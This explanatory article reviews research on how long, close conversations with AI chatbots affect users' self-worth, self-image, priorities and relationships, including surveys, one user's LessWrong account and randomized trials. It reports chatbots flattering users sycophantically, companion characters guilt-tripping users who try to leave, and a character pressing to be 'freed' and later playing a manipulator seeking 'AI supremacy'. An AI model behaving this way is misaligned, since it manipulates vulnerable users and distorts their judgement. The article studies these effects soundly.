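# How long, close conversation with a highly capable AI affects a person's self-image and relationships

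## What is said to happen to people who talk with an AI at length?

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude answer in ordinary language on almost any subject. Most people use them to look things up or get work done. A minority also talk with them about their own lives, such as a quarrel with a partner, a career choice or a bad night. Some of these conversations take place on companion AI, chatbots such as Character.AI and Replika that people make or use mainly for friendship, romance or emotional support. Some users talk for hours a day and grow attached, in roughly the sense psychologists use for a bond with someone you turn to in distress and miss when apart.

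Many onlookers think long, close conversations with an AI are bad for the people who have them. *Americans skeptical of AI chatbots for mental health support* (Becker's Behavioral Health, 2026) reported a June Pew Research Center survey in which 39% of US adults thought chatbots do more to hurt than to help people who use them for loneliness, while only 19% thought the reverse. But "hurt" covers at least four separate claims about these conversations: that they lower people's self-worth, that they make people's self-image less accurate, that they shift people's priorities, and that they damage people's relationships with others.

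### An unusual conversation partner

A chatbot is available even when a friend would be asleep, bored or busy with their own troubles. "AI is always available. It never gets bored with you," a teenager told CBS News. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) points out that current chatbots can remember earlier conversations, so users can continue a personal conversation without starting over. Chatbots also tend to agree with their users. In the survey behind Elon University's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), 35% of people who used AI for social or emotional purposes said it sometimes agrees with them too much.

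By late 2026, the best AI systems also outperform most people at many intellectual tasks, including mathematics and programming. Among humans, the most capable person someone knows seldom also has unlimited time for them and takes their side every time.

These features raise different worries. People may judge themselves against an AI that does better than they do, which is called upward comparison. If it agrees with them, they could come to think too well of their own conduct. Its patience at any hour could make friends seem like hard work. And because it knows both the subject and the user, people may come to rely heavily on its advice when making decisions.

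### Four claims that can come apart

*AI-Mediated Self* (2026) reviewed 102 papers on how people interact with computers and found six distinct framings of the self, so the terms need to be defined before the claims can be stated precisely.

Self-esteem, or self-worth, is how much worth a person believes they have. A man who burns the dinner but still thinks he is as good as his guests has kept his self-esteem. Self-efficacy is a person's belief that they can do a particular task, or tasks in general. A woman who is sure she can get a stalled car going has high self-efficacy for car repair, regardless of her self-esteem. People often confuse the two when they say that AI lowers self-worth. Someone who watches a chatbot draft a better letter than his own may lose faith in his letter-writing without thinking less of himself.

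The second claim concerns self-concept, the set of traits and roles a person believes they have, such as "patient father, poor dancer, the one in the family who fixes things". How accurate a self-concept is is separate from how flattering it is. The cause usually blamed for making it less accurate is sycophancy, an AI's tendency to affirm the user's views and actions whether or not that is warranted. Suppose a user writes that he skipped a friend's birthday because he was tired, and the chatbot praises him for protecting his energy. After enough of this, his self-esteem may well rise while his belief that he is a considerate friend becomes less true. A student who sees that the AI writes better essays than she does may instead think less of herself but judge her essays more accurately. The first two claims therefore describe partly opposing effects on self-worth. Comparison lowers it and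 flattery raises it, so for a person who gets plenty of both, it could stay about the same.

A person's priorities can change even when their self-worth and self-image don't. After months of talking with an AI, someone with a steady and accurate view of himself might still drop choir practice or care less about what his parents think. This isn't necessarily harmful, since people also change their priorities after talking with good friends. It becomes a concern when the user would reject the change on reflection, or when the AI steered him toward it.

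Finally, relationships can suffer in two ways even if the user's self-image does not change. The user may give the AI time or attention that would have gone to other people, or may come to find people less satisfying by comparison. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-week experiment in which participants discussed personal matters with an AI. Those who had a sycophantic AI became less satisfied with their dealings with other people than those who had a neutral one. But the two groups did not differ detectably in how much time they spent with others, or in how favourably they rated themselves against the average person.

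Emotional dependence can occur alongside any of the four. It means relying on the AI to manage one's feelings and being distressed when it is unavailable. For example, a woman might be unable to sleep after an argument until she has gone over it with her chatbot, and panic if the service is down that night. A person can be dependent in this sense and still have good friends and a fair opinion of herself.

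The claims also need different evidence. A questionnaire is enough to measure self-worth, because self-worth is a belief. Checking whether a user's self-image is accurate requires an outside measure, such as a test score or ratings from people who know the user. To show that a user's priorities changed, someone must have asked about them before the conversations with the AI began. For claims about relationships, the friend's or partner's account matters as much as the user's.

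### How many people do this

The share of people who use chatbots for personal reasons depends heavily on how the question is worded. In February 2026, 10% of US adults said they ever use chatbots for emotional support or advice, 4% for companionship and 42% to search for information, according to Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026). Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026) reports that 20% of adults under 30 say they use chatbots for emotional support, compared with 2% of those over 65, and 7% say they use them for companionship, compared with 1% of the older group.

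In May 2026, Elon University reported a much higher figure, classing 27% of internet-using US adults as "AI companion users". But its definition included anyone who had used a language model for entertainment in the past six months, as about two-thirds of the group had. Within the group, about 20% had turned to AI when lonely and 9% had used it for romantic chat. Those shares equal about 5% and 2% of all internet-using US adults, close to Pew's 4%.

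Most of this happens on general assistants. Of the companion users in Elon's survey, 83% had used ChatGPT in the previous six months and 8% had used Character.AI. Verasight's *Few Americans have used AI companion apps* (2026) reports higher use of specialised products: 35% of US adults said they had tried a companion app and 8% called themselves frequent users. This is hard to reconcile with Pew's finding that only 4% of adults used any chatbot for companionship. Perhaps some of Verasight's respondents counted ChatGPT as a companion app.

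Estimates for teenagers vary even more. McClain, Anderson and colleagues surveyed 1,458 Americans aged 13 to 17 in the autumn of 2025 for *How Teens Use and View AI* (2026). Of these, 12% had used chatbots for emotional support or advice and 16% for casual conversation. A few months earlier, *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (2025), by Common Sense Media, a US group that studies children's media use, had reported that 72% of teenagers had used an AI companion at least once and 52% did so at least a few times a month. Its definition included Character.AI and Replika, as well as ChatGPT or Claude when teenagers use them as companions, so the figures do not separate companion apps from general assistants. The gap between 72% and 16% must come largely from what each survey counted.

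Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026) reports that, as of March 2026, 37% of AI users aged 9 to 17 had discussed their feelings or personal problems with an AI, and 5% did so daily. Asked whom they would go to first with such a problem, 5% of all the children surveyed chose a chatbot, and most of the rest chose an adult or a friend.

Surveys depend on what people remember and will admit, but companies can analyze the conversations themselves. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), a study by ChatGPT's maker, OpenAI, and the MIT Media Lab, is the most detailed published attempt. To protect privacy, no human read the chats. Instead, a language model classified over 3 million conversations using 25 yes-or-no questions, such as whether the user was seeking support or whether the assistant used a pet name. The researchers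 compared a random sample of ChatGPT voice mode users with "power users", who had been among the 1,000 heaviest senders of voice messages on at least one day.

Even among the roughly 6,000 power users whom Phang and colleagues studied most closely, most people triggered most of the classifiers for emotional talk in fewer than 1% of their conversations. The emotional talk came from the most emotionally engaged tenth of users, and for a small number of people a given classifier fired in more than half of their conversations. In a linked survey with 4,076 responses, power users were slightly more likely than others to consider ChatGPT a friend, though only a minority in each group did. Over time, emotional talk stayed flat or fell for most power users and rose for a small number. The researchers could not tell whether the chatbot or events in those people's lives caused the rise.

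The study is biased toward emotional conversations, since in a preliminary sample most of the classifiers flagged voice conversations three to ten times as often as text ones. It is also old for this field, because the conversations date from around the end of 2024, and both the models and the number of users have changed a lot since.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) later looked for something narrower, and estimated that 0.15% of users active in a given week show possible signs of heightened emotional attachment. The company was concerned about patterns such as exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of relationships, well-being or obligations. Platformer, a technology newsletter, calculated that this amounted to 1.2 million people, based on the more than 800 million weekly users at the time. The estimate is uncertain because even a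 good detector flags many people who do not have a condition this rare, and OpenAI warned that its figures could change materially as its methods improved. Milder bonds are far more common. Among Elon's companion users, 24%, or about 6% of internet-using adults, said they would miss talking to AI about personal matters "a lot".

### Reading the studies

In the 2026 survey by Common Sense Media, 54% of children who used AI every day felt lonely at least some of the time, compared with 33% of those who used it less than once a month or never. Loneliness may lead to AI use rather than result from it, since a child without friends has more reason to talk to a chatbot and more free time to do it. Something else, such as moving to a new school, could also cause both. Researchers call this problem self-selection, meaning that people who choose heavy use already differ from those who do not.

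Following the same people over time gives somewhat better evidence. Zhang and colleagues surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later, so they could account for each person's earlier well-being. They still could not rule out that a divorce or a lost job between the surveys had both led people to the chatbot and made them unhappy. Nearly two-thirds of the original group had also dropped out.

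A randomized trial assigns participants by chance, for example to a sycophantic AI or a neutral one. The two groups will then be alike on average in loneliness, temperament and everything else, including things nobody thought to measure, so a later difference between them comes from the AI or from luck. But trials are less realistic than ordinary use. They last weeks, participants talk to a chatbot they didn't choose, and researchers cannot randomly assign people to a two-year romance. Randomization also doesn't prevent self-selection in anything participants choose for themselves. The four-week trial by MIT and OpenAI randomly assigned the type of chatbot and the kind of conversation, but participants decided how much to talk beyond a daily minimum, so its findings about heavy use could reflect self-selection, as in any survey.

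To compare results across different questionnaires, researchers convert them to an effect size. The usual one, d, is the difference between two group averages divided by the spread (standard deviation) of individual scores. A d of 0.2 is usually called small. For example, Ibrahim and colleagues measured a drop in social satisfaction, with the sycophantic group averaging 5.51 on a seven-point scale and the neutral group 5.70. The gap is 0.19 points and the reported d is 0.20, so the spread is a little under one point.

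If you pick one person at random from each group, how often will the person from the group with the higher average have the higher score? If both groups' scores follow bell curves with the same spread, the difference between the two people's scores also follows a bell curve, with an average of d standard deviations and a spread of √2 standard deviations. The chance is then Φ(d/√2), where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve below a given point. For d = 0.20, this is Φ(0.141), or about 56%, compared with 50% if there were no effect. Knowing which AI someone had talked to would therefore barely help you guess how satisfied they were.

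That d was statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce a gap that large. When a result is not significant, the effect may be zero, or it may be too small for a study of that size to detect.

Small effects can matter when many people are exposed. If everyone's score dropped by 0.2 standard deviations, the share of people below the original 10th percentile would rise from 10% to about 14%. This calculation assumes everyone's score changes by the same amount, which the usage data give some reason to doubt. If a few people do most of the emotional talking, an average drop of 0.2 could reflect no change in most users and a large change in some.

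## What do people who became attached to an AI report?

In January 2023, a software engineer calling himself "blaked" described on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI risk, how he had fallen in love with a chatbot within days. The post drew more than 200 comments. The host of the AI podcast The Cognitive Revolution, who read it aloud in the episode *Mind Hacked by AI*, notes that it predates GPT-4, which OpenAI released that spring. The chatbot was therefore much weaker than those of 2026.

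### Blaked and Charlotte

Blaked had worked in tech for more than a decade, ran a small startup and had studied AI safety for a few years. He knew that a language model writes by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next, and he dismissed such models as "stupid autocompletes". In 2022 Google had fired an engineer, Blake Lemoine, who believed that the company's LaMDA model was sentient. Blaked thought Lemoine had lost his mind.

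Blaked's contempt first gave way when a chatbot produced an answer that he thought an intelligent person would have struggled to come up with. He laughed, felt excited and began to chat more freely. He then wrote a single line of instructions on Character.AI to create Charlotte, a character described as an AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks) designed to provide the ultimate "girlfriend experience". He expected crude flattery and thought he would soon be bored. Instead they had long conversations about identity and free will, and Charlotte answered his sarcasm with her own. He called these comebacks his weak spot, because he looked for that kind of exchange with friends and partners and few people he met could match him. Constant agreement therefore doesn't explain his attachment, although Charlotte did push back in exactly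 the style he enjoyed.

He talked for hours without a break because Charlotte never ended a conversation or slowed down. He missed it when he was away from the screen, and whenever he came back, he got a warm reply at once. He soon enjoyed talking to Charlotte more than to 99% of people.

This was hard to reconcile with his belief that he was talking to an autocomplete. He reasoned that Charlotte was a character running on the AI, much as his own personality was a story running on his neurons, so either both existed or neither did. He could accept every fact about how the model worked and still believe in Charlotte, so his technical knowledge did not protect him. He consoled the chatbot when it wrote that the idea of being only a program terrified it.

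Blaked then began to feel guilty. Charlotte asked whether it was ethical to keep it imprisoned for his entertainment, and returned to the question when he tried to change the subject. He answered that he couldn't free it even if he wanted to, because he had no access to the model's weights, the numbers that hold what it has learned, and he felt terrible afterwards. He later told a commenter that he had combined several replies to make the "imprisoned" question, so the most dramatic line in the post is partly his own wording. He said the other quotations were exact apart from small edits.

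Models of that time could take in only a limited amount of recent text, so Charlotte forgot what Blaked had said half an hour earlier. He then decided to study language models seriously, design one with lasting memory, and train it on his saved conversations to bring Charlotte back. He had believed for years that AGI was the greatest threat to humanity. Now he thought that if he ever helped to build a real AGI, he could give it Charlotte's personality and put that personality in charge, and that its fondness for him might stop it from destroying the world.

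Blaked's attachment to Charlotte broke by chance, after he restarted the conversation with the same line of instructions and asked how Charlotte felt. The model wrote as if it were an escort coming off a shift, pleased at having found "a rather potent way to manipulate the minds of humans". When he pressed it about its goal, it answered that the goal was AI supremacy. Blaked recognised this as a film cliché that the model had produced because it fitted the story, but its coldness brought him to his senses. He told Charlotte that it was not an AGI, and demonstrated this with a factoring problem it got wrong. Then he described what had been happening to him. The chatbot replied that many people fall for an idea of a perfect AI partner and that it usually ends badly. He searched online and found that this was common. The system had earlier responded enthusiastically to his plan to rebuild it,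 and now it helped talk him out of the plan, mainly because it was playing a different role.

When his attachment to the AI began, Blaked was depressed after a year that had hit his industry hard, and he had just come out of a relationship. He warns readers not to give these circumstances too much weight, because doing so lets them decide that the same thing could never happen to them. That is reasonable advice, but it doesn't establish how much the breakup mattered, and he had no way of finding out.

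### How the account fits the four claims

Of the four claims, the one about priorities best fits blaked's case. Within days, he wanted to redirect his work towards a single fictional character. After he recovered, he called the central idea absurd, so he rejected the change on reflection.

His view of other people changed too. He preferred Charlotte to almost everyone, and he wrote in the comments that the experience had made him wonder how much of what people say is a kind of autocomplete. But he doesn't report neglecting or losing anyone, and a friend he confided in encouraged him to publish.

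This account gives little support to the claim about self-worth. Charlotte's apparent intelligence attracted him, but he never says that it made him feel stupid or worthless. He compared other people unfavorably with the chatbot, but seems not to have compared himself with it. Afterwards, he was embarrassed that he had fallen for it. He had believed he was immune to this kind of attachment and learned that he was not. His self-image became less flattering and more accurate, which is the opposite of what critics of AI companions usually fear.

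### The dispute in the comments

A long-standing acquaintance vouched for blaked in the thread, so most of the argument was about how to interpret the story. One commenter thought the conversation kept feeling human largely because blaked changed the subject whenever a reply made slightly too little sense, and that Lemoine had done the same with LaMDA. To show how easily the illusion broke, the commenter asked Charlotte how to bring a dead cow back to life, and it suggested a necromancer. Blaked found this funny and took it for a joke. He got sensible answers on several of his own attempts, and the two argued about the test for some time.

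Another commenter said that blaked had made no mistake. In this commenter's view, someone who wants a girlfriend experience has no reason to keep proving to himself that he is talking to a machine, so blaked had willingly deceived himself. Blaked agreed and said the comment expressed what he had struggled to put into words. He had been prepared to give the chatbot a lot of leeway and was surprised at how little it needed. He had also regenerated replies that made no sense and picked the version he liked best. A third commenter concluded that Charlotte was mainly the creation of blaked's own brain.

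Blaked's habit of picking the best replies matters when judging how capable the chatbot was, but it doesn't make his attachment less real. One user with hundreds of hours of experience argued that seeing alternative replies should destroy the illusion, because a character may be lying in one version and honest in another. Blaked had seen such contradictions and explained them away by reasoning that he too would have answered differently if someone had sneezed.

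The commenters also disagreed about who is at risk. One thought the danger was mainly to emotionally immature people who take ideas very seriously and have too little contact with the physical world. Blaked replied that he would have said much the same before it happened to him. The commenter rightly objected that this reply could be made to anyone who denies being vulnerable, whatever their reasons. Another estimated that any given person would have a 70% chance of succumbing after perhaps 100 hours of conversation, but offered no data. At least one participant felt nothing for ChatGPT because he always had the sense of controlling both sides of the exchange.

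Several others recognised themselves in the post. One person, who had laughed at chatbots since the 1990s, wrote that they had developed overwhelming romantic feelings for characters on Character.AI and were trying to give it up. Two years later, they reported that stopping had taken a few months and that they had quit mostly out of boredom, because the replies had begun to follow obvious patterns. Blaked himself went back to Charlotte soon after posting, when a commenter asked to see a sample conversation.

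### Teenagers' accounts

Blaked was an adult with an unusual amount of technical knowledge. In *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026) studied what younger users describe in posts on Reddit, a site of public discussion forums. They began with 895,600 posts from 260 forums and kept those with enough words related to attachment, overuse, isolation or distress. They then used a language model to identify posts probably written by teenagers, based on the text and without verifying anyone's age. In a check on 1,000 posts, about 95% of the model's "teenage" labels were correct, but it missed about a quarter of the teenage posts.

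The model next picked out 17,053 passages from 3,930 posts, and software grouped passages with similar meanings. Two of the researchers read the groups and sorted them into seven themes. The largest theme, with 1,730 posts, was the moral, social and academic costs of dependence. That count is too high as a measure of the problem, because it includes posts about using AI for schoolwork and getting past AI detectors, which need not involve any attachment. The next largest, with 1,553 posts, was AI as an always-available source of emotional support.

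Some of these teenagers describe the same change in how they see other people that blaked did. One said that the chatbot gave them most of what they wanted and that real people now had a harder time meeting their expectations. One user felt guilty about pursuing someone at school because it seemed to hurt the chatbot, despite knowing that the chatbot was not real. Some characters encourage such guilt by acting upset when the user is about to leave. In interviews for *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026), people also said that their companions often expressed needs, and one woman's companion constantly asked her to reassure it of her love.

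Namvarpour and colleagues also found a pattern that does not appear in Blaked's story. Teenagers who spent a lot of time playing a character sometimes noticed their own personality becoming more like the character's, and one was uncomfortable with how far this had gone. This change in self-concept comes from the user's own role-play rather than from praise or comparison. It can also be welcome. Trying out different pronouns in a chat helped one user realise that their assigned gender did not fit, and another became confident enough to confess to a crush after practising romantic conversations with an AI.

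An earlier and smaller study looked more closely at teenagers who were worried about their use. Namvarpour, Brofsky and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives*, examined 318 posts from the Character.AI forum by users who gave their age as 13 to 17. The researchers labelled each post with the patterns it mentioned:

| Pattern | Share of the 318 posts |
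|---|---|
| Frustration with their own use | 18.9% |
| Attachment to a character | 13.5% |
| Putting Character.AI before everything else | 12.6% |
| Lost relationships and growing isolation | 7.6% |
| Giving up hobbies | 5.0% |
| Quitting and then returning | 4.7% |

One 14-year-old wrote that the app had distorted their image of themselves and made them feel awful, but didn't explain how. Another teenager remembered being a confident, driven student with top grades and felt that this drive had gone. These posts are more relevant to the claims about self-image and self-worth than anything in blaked's account. But neither teenager blames an unflattering comparison with the AI. Their feelings are at least as likely to come from hours of use they could not control and the work they neglected meanwhile.

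### How often it happens, and why

People who used other products, and started for other reasons, report experiences similar to Blaked's. In *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026), one interviewee's conversations grew from about two hours to the whole day. *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (2026) describes someone who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with a companion over more than a year, then grieved when an update made it colder. This person, too, knew that the system was not human. These accounts show that casual use can grow into attachment and that knowing what the AI is doesn't reliably prevent it. They also include feelings that few questionnaires would cover, such as guilt towards a chatbot over a crush at school.

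The percentages in the table don't measure how common these experiences are among teenagers. The researchers searched a forum of over 2.5 million members for words such as "addict", "obsess" and "unhealthy", which excluded most users who were content with their chatbot. People who didn't mention losing friends may also still have lost some. Broader samples of Reddit have a similar problem. In *Technically Love* (2026), a study of posts about romance with AI, 558 posts, or 17%, dealt mainly with the users' own behaviour and its consequences. *Me and My Bot* (2026) points out that researchers who select posts in which people disclose a romance cannot tell how much of the wider discussion concerns the writer's own relationship.

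Causes are even harder to identify from a post. In the smaller study by Namvarpour and colleagues, 18 posts described using Character.AI less after making friends, starting a relationship or finding other things to do, as one would expect if loneliness had been driving the use. But another teenager had stopped answering the friend who introduced them to the app, which suggests that the chatbot was replacing people in their life. Both could be true of the same person at different times. Neither Blaked nor his readers can know whether he would have fallen for Charlotte a year earlier, before the breakup. Randomized trials are better suited to such questions, including trials of relationship-seeking AI, a model adjusted to act as if it wants a bond with the user.

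## How does the attachment form, and how strong is it?

When two people grow close, one usually tells the other something personal, gets an understanding reply, and feels safe enough to say more. Many researchers think attachment to a chatbot grows in much the same way. The AI responds warmly, so the user discloses more. The replies then feel more understanding because they address something that matters to the user, who returns sooner. This cycle can repeat many times in an evening of chatting.

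### Testing the steps

The early steps of attachment have some experimental support. Dolan (2026), in *Psychologists pinpoint the conversational mechanisms that help humans bond with AI*, describes two experiments by the psychologists Telari, Gabbiadini and Riva. In one, 163 people in Italy chatted with a chatbot for eight minutes about anything they liked. Hidden instructions made it warm and empathetic for one group and factual for another, while a third group got the default version. People who had the warm version felt closer to it, enjoyed the chat more and thought it more capable of emotion. The default version scored about the same as the factual one.

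In the other experiment, with 158 people, the chatbot asked either small-talk questions or deeply personal ones, again in a warm or a factual style. The personal questions got people to open up, but they increased closeness only indirectly. People who disclosed more found the chatbot more responsive, and people who found it responsive felt closer to it. The chatbot's tone mattered more than the depth of the topic. The researchers controlled the questions and the tone but not how responsive people found the chatbot, so the evidence that this perception links disclosure to closeness is correlational.

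Some companion products prompt disclosure constantly. In the interviews for *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, one man told his companion that he felt a bit down, talked about it and felt better. The companion then kept the chat going by asking him to describe the feeling further. Another man's companion asked him, as he left for school, to tell it all about his day that evening. Such prompts could plausibly bring people back, but interviews can't show how often they do.

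The one long-term test did not support the last step, from disclosure to returning. Zhang and colleagues surveyed Character.AI users twice, about a year apart, and found that early disclosure predicted neither how intensively people used chatbots later nor whether they still used Character.AI. But people one standard deviation higher in early intensity of use were, on average, 0.28 standard deviations higher in later disclosure, and they were also more likely to have kept using the app. Perhaps people form the habit first and confide later. It is also possible that confiding and returning reinforce each other over days, which two surveys a year apart could miss.

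Part of the bond may come from what users bring to it. *How AI Companionship Develops* (Hwang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a study in which 110 people who already had an AI companion talked once a week for four weeks with a plain chatbot that the researchers had built. At first they saw it quite differently from their own companion, but from the third week they began to see the two more similarly, as their view of the chatbot moved toward their view of the companion. This suggests that experienced users can carry a way of relating from one AI to another fairly quickly, but it offers little evidence about newcomers.

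### A dial for warmth

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports two randomized trials with 3,534 British adults. The trials came close to varying only the chatbot's warmth, which is necessary to isolate its effects over weeks. The researchers were mainly from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies risks from AI.

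They controlled the warmth with a steering vector. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers that the later layers use to choose the next word. Such a list is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and moving the point in certain directions changes the character of the reply. A steering vector is one of these directions. The researchers added it to the model's internal numbers at a single layer:

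h′ = h + λv

Here h is the original list of numbers, v is the steering vector and λ is its strength. With λ at 0, the model behaves normally. At +1, it jokes, expresses feelings, claims to have had personal experiences and shows a personal interest in the user. At −1, it is cold and formal.

To find v, the team used language models to write thousands of pairs of replies. Both replies in a pair answered the same message, but one tried to build a relationship and the other avoided it. The team then trained v so that adding it made the relationship-seeking replies more probable and subtracting it made them less probable. They applied v to Llama-3.1-70B, a Meta model whose weights anyone can download.

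The team steered the model rather than simply telling it to be friendly, because users can talk a model out of its instructions. When simulated users asked for a different style halfway through a chat, models that had only written instructions shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale of relationship-seeking, while strongly steered models shifted by less than 0.25. The steering strength, λ, can also be set to intermediate levels that are hard to specify in words. In a preliminary study with 297 people, ratings of how relationship-seeking the model was rose steadily with λ, and its replies stayed coherent.

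But the model's sycophancy score on a standard test also rose, from 36.9% at a λ of −1.5 to 88.6% at +1.5. The trials used a narrower range, from −1 to +1, but the warmer models in them probably flattered people more too. Part of any effect that the report below attributes to relationship-seeking may therefore come from the models agreeing with people more.

In the main trial, 1,996 people talked with the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, and about 91% of them finished. The researchers randomly assigned each person one of five strengths (−1, −0.5, 0, +0.5 or +1), a topic (personal matters or UK government policy), and a model with or without summaries of their earlier chats. In the other trial, 1,506 people had a single session and answered a follow-up survey about a month later. The researchers did not randomly assign people between the trials, so comparisons between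 the trials are weaker evidence than comparisons within them.

After each conversation, participants rated how likeable, engaging and helpful the AI was. Every Friday they answered questions about attachment, the main one being how sad they felt that the week's conversations were over. Before and after the month, they also filled in standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, well-being, loneliness and social contact. The table compares people who had a relationship-seeking model (λ above 0) with people who had a relationship-avoiding one (λ below 0).

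| Rating, from 0 to 100 | Difference in points |
|---|---|
| Engaging | +7.4 |
| Likeable | +5.4 |
| Helpful | +0.2 (not significant) |
| Sad that the conversations are over | +6.0 |
| Feels understood by the AI | +10.3 |
| Relies on the AI | +2.7 |
| Comfortable sharing personal thoughts | +2.5 |
| More like a friend than a tool | +14.5 |
| Likely to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |

More warmth increased attachment only up to a point. Engagement, attachment, seeing the AI as a friend and wanting AI companionship in future all peaked at a λ of about +0.5 and were lower at +1. Kirk and colleagues suggest that people recoil when a machine displays too much emotion or claims experiences it can't have had. They also scored 100 models released from 2023 to 2025. The median 2025 model had a λ of about 0.28, already closer to the peak than to neutral. The models of late 2026 could be on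 either side of the peak.

### Liking less, wanting more

Psychologists who study addiction distinguish between enjoying something ("liking") and being driven to seek it out ("wanting"). The two usually go together, but some heavy smokers crave cigarettes that no longer give them much pleasure.

Kirk and colleagues found a mild version of this split. In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking models 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones. By the twentieth, the gap was 4 points. Ratings of the relationship-seeking models fell by 0.17 points per session, or about 3 points over the month, while ratings of the relationship-avoiding models rose by slightly more. Meanwhile, sadness at the end of the week's conversations grew by 1.9 points per week across all groups, and it grew faster the warmer the model was. From the first Friday to the last, it grew about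 2 points more with a model at +0.5 on the warmth scale than with one at −0.5.

These are small changes on a 100-point scale, and most of the increase in sadness came in the final week, when participants were about to lose the AI. They were also about to lose a pleasant daily task that paid £12 an hour. That second loss could explain some of the increase that all groups shared, but not the difference between warm and cold models, since everyone was paid the same.

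To measure attachment without relying on what people said about their feelings, the researchers let participants spend some extra time saying goodbye to the AI at the end of the month, and 44% did. The odds of saying goodbye were about twice as high as after a single session. But people with the coldest model also said goodbye fairly often, so the relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding groups did not differ significantly overall. Of those who said goodbye to the coldest model, 15.8% felt worse afterwards, compared with 2% to 3.5% at the other strengths.

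People's sense of being understood fell by 1.7 points per week, and it fell faster with warmer models. This conflicts with the proposed loop, in which each round of disclosure makes the replies feel more understanding. Still, relative to people who discussed policy, those who discussed personal matters became more comfortable sharing personal thoughts and came to rely on the AI more.

Kirk and colleagues then sorted participants by whether their own liking and wanting had gone up or down. For 45%, both rose. For 23%, wanting rose while liking fell, a pattern the researchers call a sign of dependency forming. Everyone was placed in one of four groups, so even a slight rise in wanting and a slight fall in liking put a person in this one, and it included many people with relationship-avoiding models. The effect of the AI's behaviour is the difference between the two kinds of model, which was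 about one extra case of the pattern for every 23 people given a relationship-seeking model instead of a relationship-avoiding one. When people also discussed personal matters, as users of companion AI do, it was one extra case for every 11.

People felt a little better straight after talking with a relationship-seeking model, but the boost shrank over the month. The warm and cold groups ended with the same emotional health, and the 95% confidence interval of −0.05 to +0.05 standard deviations suggests that any difference was very small. Social health, a combination of loneliness and social contact, did not differ detectably either. People who had discussed personal matters ended with slightly worse emotional health than people who had discussed policy, by 0.06 standard deviations. Compared with people who had only one session, however, the policy group had improved and the personal group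 had stayed level. Talking about their problems probably didn't harm these participants, but discussing policy might have helped them more.

### Does it matter how much the AI knows about you?

People seem likely to grow more attached to an AI that remembers their sister's name and last month's job interview than to one that starts afresh each time. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues tested this at Google DeepMind in *Tailored to you* (2026). For five consecutive days, 992 people spent 15 to 20 minutes each day getting advice about their relationships from an AI. One group's AI received summaries of the earlier conversations. Another group's AI received a profile based on a long questionnaire about the person's life, habits and personality. The control group's AI had only the current chat. Both personalised groups rated their AI as much better informed about them than the control group did.

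Personalisation made no detectable difference to closeness. People in all three groups felt closer to the AI with each session, at about the same rate. Their ratings of its competence and usefulness, the nearest the study came to measuring trust, followed the same pattern. Participants also became more willing to follow its advice over the five days, though the two personalised groups started out less willing than the control group (d of −0.35 and −0.41). Akbulut and colleagues suggest that people may dislike a stranger who seems to know them. But on the first day, the AI with memory had nothing to remember, only instructions on how to personalise its replies, so those instructions may have put people off.

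Memory may have affected disclosure without users noticing. All groups reported deeper and more intimate conversations as the days passed, with no difference between groups. But when the researchers counted the personal details in the messages, the count rose faster for people whose AI had memory. Their average over the whole study was 3.34, against 3.04 in the control group, a difference that just missed statistical significance. The researchers had not planned this analysis, so it needs repeating.

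After the five days, people in the control and memory groups were less comfortable asking other people for advice than before. The questionnaire group did not show this drop. The researchers think this is because an AI working from a file seems more like a machine, and so is a less natural substitute for a friend, but they didn't test this explanation.

Everyone in this study used an AI, so the changes shared by all groups may not be due to the AI. Each day also had its own topic, from the foundations of a good relationship to setting boundaries with a particular person, and these topics may have caused some of the growth in intimacy.

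Kirk and colleagues likewise found that memory had little effect, moving people's view of the AI from tool towards friend by 3 points, compared with 14.5 for a relationship-seeking manner. Even without memory, the relationship-seeking models gave people a stronger impression that the AI had personalised its replies to them, so a warm tone can apparently be enough to make people feel known.

Closeness grew over the five days that Akbulut and colleagues followed people, while the sense of being understood declined in the study by Kirk and colleagues, who took their first weekly measurement on the fifth day. The results may differ because of this timing. A bond that strengthens in the first week and then loses some of its warmth would fit both.

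### Is it attachment?

In attachment theory, which psychologists first developed to explain the tie between small children and their carers, attachment means more than the fondness people have for a car or a favourite mug. An attachment figure serves four functions, and a toddler at a playground with her father shows all of them. She keeps him within reach (proximity seeking), runs to him when she falls over (safe haven), dares to try the big slide because he is there (secure base), and cries if he leaves (separation distress).

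*Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) describes a critical review by Onour Impram, Attila Szabo and colleagues in the journal *Addictive Behaviors Reports*. They applied this definition to 12 original studies of robots, scripted chatbots and newer AI systems, and examined what each had measured. The studies showed that people form bonds that matter to them, but did not show attachment in the full sense or a distinct behavioural addiction.

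One of the 12 is a survey of students who used Replika. In it, 90% reported loneliness, and 90% said they received moderate to high social support from the chatbot. Such support overlaps with a safe haven, but it doesn't show whether the students missed Replika when they couldn't use it, or took more risks in life because they had it.

The records of the review's original literature search did not survive, so the team had to check and partly rebuild its selection afterwards, and they do not claim to have found every relevant study. The review also interprets the studies without pooling their numbers. More importantly, a study that didn't test for a secure base can't show that users lack one. The review therefore shows only that evidence of full attachment to an AI is missing, and such attachment may still exist.

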